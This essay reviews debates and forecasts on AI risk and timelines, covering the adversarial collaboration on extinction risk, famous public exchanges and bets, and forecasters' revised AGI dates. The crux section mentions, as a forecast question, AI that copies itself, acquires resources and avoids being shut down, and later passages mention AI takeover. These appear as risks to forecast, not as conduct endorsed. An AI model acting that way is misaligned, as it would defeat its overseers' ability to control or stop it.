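For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give it more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

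The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. All of them forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

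| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, or about a fifth, nearly all because the concerned group changed its forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they were responding to policy, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

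The effects of news and debate are hard to separate here. One of the three forecasters who mentioned policy had left regulation out of the original estimate and had since thought about it harder, as a debate is supposed to make people do. Even so, an organiser who looked only at the medians would overestimate the discussion's effect.

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. At the end of the project, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other group had written for itself. Sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard, and concerned participants could explain why killing everyone would be difficult and why long chains of theoretical reasoning often fail. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks to reach.

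### A 405-year disagreement about dates

Although the project was about risk, it also found a large disagreement about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

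The sceptics and the concerned group would give similar answers to a survey that asked only whether powerful AI will arrive this century, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly.

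The question about displacement is vague enough that two people could picture the same future and answer differently, so the year 2450 shouldn't be taken too literally. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow the advice of AIs that served them faithfully, or gradually merging with AI.

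*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments from podcast interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists, also found that the two sides differ mainly in their predictions and ideas of cause and effect, and less in their moral values. This should make the disagreement easier to settle with evidence, if the evidence arrives in time.

### How much would one answer settle?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to come true and, if it did, how likely they would then think an existential catastrophe was.

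The best crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The effect on one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, shows how the measure works:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
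| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, the calculation needs a single probability for the crux, and the two disagree about that as well. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds, which comes to 22.2%:

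expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer should therefore narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point. The published figure is slightly higher, at 1.2 points (5.35%), because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael both become more worried, but Yael's worry increases so much more that their disagreement grows. They converge only if METR doesn't find those abilities, and then almost entirely because Yael becomes less worried.

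Other questions did worse. A negative number in the last column means that the answer would be expected to widen the gap for the median pair:

| Question, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned: chance of yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
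| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | −1.6% |
| The economy grows over 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | −5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

According to the participants' 2023 answers, a yes to the question about mathematics would leave the median forecast at 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among sceptics, the same as at the end of the project. An advance in AI's abilities can therefore be very surprising without being a crux for this dispute.

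The cruxes are weak partly because a sceptic whose forecast is near zero must expect most news to change it very little. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Arithmetic doesn't explain everything, though. Two sides can be far apart even when one question could close most of the gap, although the Institute suggests that they would already disagree less. Its own report gives a hypothetical example in which Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They differ only because Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob 44%, so learning whether it happens would settle nearly all of their disagreement. The participants looked hard for a question like that and didn't find one, which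 is good evidence that their disagreement isn't mainly about the years before 2030.

### Should rational people have agreed?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look suspicious. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational agents must have identical current probabilities if they started with identical priors (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) and if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when all the agents know it, all of them know that they all know it, and so on without end. The agents don't have to exchange arguments, because a rational agent's probability is evidence of what that agent has seen.

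Suppose that Ann and Ben both start with even odds on some milestone and then see independent pieces of evidence. Ann's favours the milestone by 4 to 1, which takes her to 80%. Ben's counts against it by 2 to 1, which takes him to 33%. When they hear each other's numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine the two:

1 × 4 × ½ = 2, or odds of 2 to 1

Both end at 67%. But if Ben had started with odds of 1 to 99, the same pooled evidence would raise his odds only to 2 to 99, or about 2%. He and Ann would still be 65 points apart after sharing everything they knew.

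Identical priors are the condition that most clearly fails in the AI debates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The groups also gave different weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, so one group treated the same essay as stronger evidence than the other did.

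The other conditions were not met either. The participants forecasting for 2070 and 2100 were not perfectly rational. They could read one another's numbers, but they lacked common knowledge of rationality because they doubted each other's reasoning. Blake, for example, complained that the concerned side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

Each group also deferred more to its own side. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if three of five respected alignment researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. Sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

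Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new information. Their explanation is reasonable, and Aumann's theorem relies on the same mechanism. The mechanism works poorly between camps when each treats only its own members' opinions as informative.

### Deliberation on other subjects

Discussion often helps forecasters, which makes the results more surprising. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise over several rounds. Anonymity keeps senior people from dominating. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary meetings or a plain average of first guesses. Their estimates also converge, but convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since seeing the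 group's median gives people a reason to move towards it whether or not it is right.

In the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical forecasting contest that identified the first superforecasters, team members who shared information and criticised one another's reasoning were more accurate than people who worked alone. In a later comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. People who forecast on that schedule soon learn which colleagues and which kinds of argument to trust. Forecasters debating what will happen by 2100 can't learn this from results. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock raised this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), before the tournament began.

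Psychologists have used adversarial collaborations for longer than forecasters have, usually to design a study that both sides accept as a fair test. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies of 6,181 Americans that tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and people's willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. Forecasters can't run an experiment on the arrival of AGI, so the closest they can come is to agree on a crux and wait for events to resolve it.

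Few scholars give up their positions in adversarial collaborations, even when these include experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of this last group said they now knew when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. By that standard, the AI collaboration's failure to change many forecasts was not unusual, and it did identify where the participants disagreed.

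### From extinction to dates

Timeline disputes should be easier to settle than disputes about extinction. Many forecasters put the probability of milestones within the next few years well above zero, so evidence can change their estimates more, and new measurements arrive every few months. Whether a crux helps depends on which part of the timeline argument the two sides disagree about.

Suppose that Ann and Ben are forecasting whether an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2029, and that their proposed crux is whether AI's time horizon reaches one month by the end of 2027. In the first case below, they disagree about the projection rule, which is how fast the horizon will grow. In the second, they disagree about the bridge, which is what a long horizon implies. The figures are invented:

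| | Chance that the horizon reaches a month | Automated Coder if it does | Automated Coder if it doesn't | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: Ann | 70% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Case 1: Ben | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Case 2: Ann | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Case 2: Ben | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

In the first case, either answer closes the entire 35-point gap. In the second, the gap grows from 40 points to 50 if the horizon reaches a month and shrinks to 30 if it doesn't, so the expected change is zero. Ann and Ben could argue about METR's graph for years without addressing their real disagreement.

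The Institute uses conditional trees to look for better questions. Researchers ask AI experts which events would most change their view of AI risk, then which earlier events would make those more or less likely, and arrange the answers as a tree with a probability on each branch. Some of the experts' suggestions went into the adversarial collaboration. In its 2024 report on the method, the Institute found that questions from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This shows that interviews produce better questions, but not that the answers reduce disagreement.

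METR's 2025 pilot study on the acceleration of AI research addressed the timeline dispute more directly. Experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI was to speed up AI research sharply in the next few years, and how that would affect society. The separate questions distinguish people who doubt the acceleration from people who expect it but doubt that it would change much outside the AI companies.

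Sarma and colleagues argue that debates should aim to show whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, because governments need to know this more than they need a consensus. The adversarial collaboration partly identified where its 22 participants differed. Most expected that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would be in charge.

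## What have public exchanges between opposing camps settled?

The Institute's debaters had moderators, deadlines and forecasts recorded in advance. Most arguments about AI timelines have none of these, because they take place in blog posts, published chats and podcasts. Four of the best known, which began between 2008 and 2025, can be compared with what happened afterwards.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

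In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how suddenly AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve its own design might do so repeatedly, and so quickly that one project could outrun the rest of the world, which the debaters called "FOOM". Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. As Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people would improve many technologies over decades, each invention making others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways.

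Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other in the debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. One of Hanson's concluding posts is called "What Core Argument?", and the post that announces an agreement, "We Agree: Get Froze", is about preserving one's body after death. According to Dai and Crowley in the same book, the two men debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

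A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored Yudkowsky and Hanson only on their debate texts from 2008 to 2013, to avoid picking out unusually good or bad predictions. It found that Hanson was right about what may be the main trend in AI since then, that progress came from applying old methods with far more computing power. Yudkowsky had expected new ideas to matter more. In 2021 he conceded that deep learning had advanced much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for against Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his arguments, so the concession did not bring him closer to Hanson's view.

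Readers disputed even the verdict on computing power. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained only a little from modern chips but a lot from the 2017 paper that introduced today's standard network design, even on old hardware, though nobody can run that experiment. Another commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* was willing to judge only two of the questions and would wait on most of the others, since Hanson thinks the decisive period is far off and Yudkowsky expects things to change a lot before it comes.

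Events since then fit neither prediction well. In 2026 the leading American AI companies were at most two months apart, whereas Yudkowsky had described a single project pulling far ahead of the rest. But METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate suggests faster change than the decades Hanson expected. The question they were debating, whether progress explodes once AI does all the research, is still open.

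### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, who also expected AI to transform the world but thought the economy would speed up gradually first. Christiano's view relied partly on the observation that single innovations almost always have a small effect. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked why that should matter, since the usual size of innovations can't change whether there is an algorithm that reasons like a scientist on modest hardware. That is true, but the usual size is still evidence about how likely such an algorithm is, which is all Christiano's argument required.

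Yudkowsky and Christiano did not settle their disagreement by arguing about the past. Yudkowsky kept returning to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and said it should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano disagreed and found the repetition frustrating. A bet on the future would have been a fairer test, but they had trouble finding one because Yudkowsky's view was mostly about what happens near the end and implied little about the next few years.

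Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, as he recounts in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky's final figure was "more than 16%". Having to specify the bet therefore at least doubled Christiano's estimate, three years before anyone knew the result.

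In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. If Yudkowsky won, he would gain one bit, which means that an observer should double the odds of his being the better guide. This follows from the two forecasts:

if AI wins gold: 16% ÷ 8% = 2

if it doesn't: 84% ÷ 92% ≈ 0.91

An observer who began by trusting Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would give Yudkowsky's view 67% after a gold and 48% without one. A commenter worked out the same stakes in play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano risks 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. A gold would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, while no gold would leave Yudkowsky with 963 and Christiano with 1,037.

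AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The two had never agreed whether the deadline was that summer's Olympiad or the end of the year, but the result met both deadlines. It favoured Yudkowsky by at least one bit of evidence. He had given only a minimum probability, so if his real figure was 30%, the evidence in his favour was nearly four to one.

The result shows that AI's mathematical ability advanced faster than Christiano expected. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI progress will be sudden, because fast but steady progress would also have produced an early gold medal. Another commenter had wanted a question that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not and Christiano thought unlikely, perhaps with a lower score as the target. Someone replied that a 16% chance of a huge advance doesn't imply a 50% chance of a moderate one. If Yudkowsky expected progress to come in jumps,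 there may have been no such question.

By November 2026, Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought together three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on timelines. In *AI Timelines*, he asked them when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40. They debated their reasons in writing for three hours.

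Kokotajlo and Cotra mostly agreed on how AI progress would unfold but disagreed about the numbers. Both expected AI companies to keep scaling up quickly for a few years by buying more of the chips already available, then to slow down once they needed new chip factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that slowdown, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% amounts to one bit of evidence (strictly, a little over one and a half), which people can easily pick up somewhere but can hardly argue about. Spending on training is still growing fast, so this disagreement will stay unresolved until about 2028.

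They also disagreed about how much to allow for delays. Cotra and Erdil thought that big projects usually take some multiple of the expected time. Kokotajlo replied that this applies to plans made by imagining one step after another, but not to trends. For example, people who project a fall in chip prices don't halve the slope to allow for bad luck. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, but had already doubled the time in his own estimate, moving it to 2027. He conceded that he had been wrong to assume AI companies would always take the fastest route.

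A third disagreement was about how much AI engineers would speed up research. Kokotajlo thought his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with an AI that worked like a remote engineer. One of the others thought that even doubling the pace of AI research was at least as big a step as raising AI's economic value from $100 billion a year to $10 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion a year in July 2026. Only months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. If AI is the main cause of the doubling, this supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI companies would benefit from AI engineers long before the wider economy did.

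Erdil's main crux was transfer, the ability to apply learning to something very different. GPT-4 could write programs but reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses, and he expected such odd gaps to last. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game within an hour. He said he would probably move substantially towards her view. She didn't expect such a demonstration soon either, but thought AI could speed up AI research without this ability, much as a bear catches salmon by instinct.

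Erdil also distrusted arguments with startling conclusions, including his own. He gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power captured what mattered, and said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he were sure they did. Kokotajlo considered such caution a poor guide to the truth. No single event can settle their disagreement, but Erdil's case would weaken if a series of startling conclusions came true.

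### What the 2023 forecasts show now

Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario and asked how likely each person would think AGI by 2027 if it came true one stage at a time:

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Summer 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
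| Early 2025: a model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Summer 2025: AI is said to double researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of its company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Over the first four stages, the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil grows from 44 points to 60, although the news never moves them in opposite directions. It closes only at the last stage, because Erdil mistakenly took that stage to mean that AI was running the entire company. When one of the others questioned his answer, he said that if AI did only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. The gap would then be about 65 points.

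Events moved more slowly than in this scenario, which Kokotajlo later said was a thought experiment about a year faster than his median forecast. In August 2026 he estimated the uplift from AI coding at 2x, a level reached a year earlier in the scenario.

Events moved much faster than in Erdil's median scenario. He expected AI to win Olympiad gold in about five years, and it took less than two. He expected a leading AI company to earn about $30 billion a year after ten years, and the larger of OpenAI and Anthropic passed that in under three. His broader expectation, that AI would be valuable in 2033 without having transformed the economy, could still prove right. In a later comment, he shortened his estimate of the time until remote jobs are automated from 40 years to 30, mentioning revenue in particular. But he noted that AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks was only about on trend.

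Kokotajlo and Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, met again in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo's odds on this question were at least 4 times Erdil's, compared with about 16 times in 2023, when the question was whether AGI would arrive by 2027. The milestones differ, so this is only a rough sign of convergence.

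Their main disagreement had also become more specific. Erdil doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI finds much better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data so quickly that ten years of progress takes about six months. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. The video game prediction is close to the demonstration he once said would change his mind, although an AI could beat a game after long practice without being able to learn it in an hour. His median forecast for full automation is now 2040.

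Kokotajlo has since repeated the scenario exercise with other people. He reports that they got more from having to write out their own median scenario than from the discussion afterwards.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The same month that *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival view, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species whose intelligence determines what happens to everyone else.

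In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, and people then adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. The last step is usually the slowest, and better methods do little to speed it up. AI might find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They think slow adoption also limits how fast AI's abilities can improve, because an AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in the real world, which it can do only as fast as organisations allow.

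AI 2027 assumes nearly the reverse, that sufficiently capable AI removes the obstacles itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why a middle ground is hard to find. According to daily.dev's summary, the two views start from different assumptions about how technology changes society. Averaging their dates would produce a forecast that follows from neither set of assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people who moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it, since the view never depended on models being weak. By the same logic, a very strong model wouldn't refute it.

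In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors revised until they all accepted it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

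The most useful concessions depend on a shared definition of "strong AGI". The term means AI that learns, adapts, works independently and cooperates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 team conceded that AI would be a normal technology until roughly when strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks soon, yet neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed on several policies, such as outside audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems.

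They still disagreed about how far benchmark scores overstate usefulness. Naam has since calculated from company data that, at 80% success, the task lengths in AI 2027's curve are 111 times those OpenAI records internally and 114 times Google's. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how large that overstatement is, though the curve was an illustration, not the output of AI 2027's model.

A year later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorted opinions by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. Many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only AI's power seriously, while defenders of existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously, and they treat obstacles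 such as slow clinical trials as things to study and perhaps reform.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. In 2025 they said they had discussed AI improving itself only briefly because they thought outside obstacles would stop it from leading to superintelligence. Measuring progress towards self-improving AI is now first on their research agenda. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents.

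### Do both sides predict the same things until late?

The failed workshop supports an objection to comparing worldviews at all. If two views predict the same events until just before AI surpasses people, correct predictions about 2025 do little to show which is right, and evidence that could distinguish them may come too late to be useful.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report on Anthropic bears on how soon AI will automate AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence later don't dispute that step. They doubt the next one, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, because AI would still have to gather data in other fields. Erdil made the same distinction in 2023 when he withdrew his 95% figure.

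But the overlap was never complete. Erdil's predictions about revenue and the Olympiad differed from Kokotajlo's expectations by years, and events quickly distinguished them. Small differences can also add up. If ten independent results are each 1.2 times as likely on the first view as on the second, together they favour the first by 1.2^10, or about six to one. AI results are rarely independent, so the real figure would be lower.

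The overlap in the Asterisk statement also depended on the dates people held at the time. Everyone expected strong AGI to arrive in 2029 or later, though the AI 2027 authors "only barely" did. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a similar milestone, would arrive by the end of 2027. The two camps now therefore have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the workshop.

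The two sides may still disagree about the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI depends on an AI's surroundings as well as the AI itself, so an AI that beats experts in a company's own tests might not count for them. If no such AI appears by 2028, the AI Futures Project can point out that its forecast also allowed for later dates. In their Asterisk statement, the two sides promised to work together on metrics that would show sooner which future is arriving. Performance on open-ended research is a good candidate, because the AI Futures Project expects AI to master such research within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to keep falling short.

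### Definitions, predictions and bets

The exchanges that produced something checkable had a definition that both sides used. Defining "strong AGI" let Narayanan and Kapoor say what would refute them, whereas loose wording made Erdil's 95% useless. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That test is also too loose, because two people could try the same product and disagree about whether it had passed.

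Participants also had to give numbers for the near future. Erdil described his median world in a few paragraphs, without an opponent, and readers have learned more about his view from that description than from most of the three-hour argument.

Bets discourage vagueness, but even a precise bet can fail to test what the two sides disagree about. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus from the AI critic), describes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. A crash required two of three figures to fall below set levels: $1.6 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue, $400 million for Anthropic's and $8.5 billion for Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. The AI companies' growth has all but decided the bet. But the result doesn't help readers choose between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, since both are compatible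 with an AI industry that makes a lot of money.

People who predict early dates have a further reason to refuse bets. A commenter on *AI Timelines* declined one because he couldn't see how he would benefit from it. Suppose a sceptic pays him $1,000 now and he must pay back $2,000 in five years if AI hasn't transformed the world. An ordinary loan at 8% would cost him about $1,470, and if AI had made money worthless, he wouldn't have to worry about repaying the loan either. The loan is better for him whatever happens, so his refusal to bet is weak evidence of how sincerely he holds his view.

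Winning a bet also doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the two bettors had clear terms and a named judge, but one of them, Michael Vassar, still asked the other how to use such wins to change people's minds. Christiano had already tried one answer before the result, writing that an Olympiad gold might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

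## Do forecasters change their dates because of arguments or new data?

Erdil shortened his timeline after AI companies earned far more than he had forecast, not during his three hours of debate with Kokotajlo and Cotra. Other forecasters have revised their dates several times and published their reasons, so readers can check whether his case is typical.

### A record of revisions

The table below sorts forecasters' stated reasons for changing their dates into three kinds. A new measurement is a fact about AI that the forecaster didn't have before. A corrected model is one where the forecaster fixed a mistake or changed a premise, which changed the date even though the facts were much the same. Persuasion means the forecaster changed the date because of what other people argued or believed.

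The 2026 entries for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from three updates, one by AI Futures Project in April and two by Lifland and colleagues in August and November. Cotra's March entry comes from her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). For Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, the old date comes from his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, and Mowshowitz reports the new one.

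| When | Forecaster and milestone | Old date | New date | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | A lower bar; short training horizons more plausible | Corrected model |
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 | 2028 | Several, with METR's first time-horizon graph a minor one | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | Rebuilt model | Corrected model |
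| December 2025 | Lifland, AGI | 2031 | Start of 2035 | Rebuilt model | Corrected model |
| March 2026 | Cotra, time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours | Results for Claude Opus 4.6 | Measurement |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons; lower threshold | Mostly measurement |
| April 2026 | Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons | Measurement |
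| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Uplift and revenue methods; a new check of AI 2027's pace | Corrected model and measurement |
| August 2026 | Lifland, Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | The same | Corrected model and measurement |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | End of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Measurement |
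| November 2026 | Lifland, SAR | Later than Kokotajlo's | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Measurement |
| November 2026 | Cotra, superintelligence | 2036, for automating remote jobs | Within a year, on a simple extrapolation | METR's report on Anthropic | Measurement |
| November 2026 | Patel, superintelligence | 2032, for AI that learns a job as people do | By 2030 | METR's report on Anthropic | Measurement, perhaps persuasion |

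The last two rows compare different milestones, so they show a direction but not the size of the change.

Every revision since the start of 2026 has been towards faster progress, and new measurements contributed to all of them. The largest move towards later dates, in December 2025, came mainly from correcting a model. Criticism from titotal contributed to that correction by exposing a bug rather than by changing anyone's view of AI. It is the clearest case here of an opponent's argument changing a date.

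Forecasters never cite persuasion as their main reason for changing their dates, but they sometimes cite it as a smaller one. In April, AI Futures Project gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting earlier dates for automated research than its own. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been good evidence against one. In August, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt about the growth of uplift, which added six months to his simple projection for an Automated Coder.

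### Why stated reasons can mislead

A forecaster who lists five reasons for a revision rarely says how much each one contributed, and may not know. The forecaster also leaves out motives that are uncomfortable to admit, such as not wanting to be the last to change their date.

Measurements and judgements are also hard to separate. Kokotajlo's April revision looks like a response to data, but one part of it was a decision to lower the 80% time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's data show how far AI has come, not how far it has to go. With a constant doubling time of four months, his new figure at the time, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by:

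4 × log₂(3 ÷ 1) ≈ 6 months

Cotra's March revision also combined data with an argument. She didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Her new forecast of over 100 hours was far above the 80th percentile of her January forecast, which was 40 hours.

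Cotra also drew on a colleague's idea that very long projects are mostly made up of shorter ones. If a manager could divide a year's work into tasks of a week or two, AI that handled those tasks reliably might do the whole project. She doubted this would fully work, but it was one reason she could no longer set a firm limit on what AI might do by December.

Other forecasters made her doubt another of her forecasts, but only until new results came out. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her this seemed a bit high. After the Opus 4.6 results, 10% felt about right to her again, according to Planned Obsolescence.

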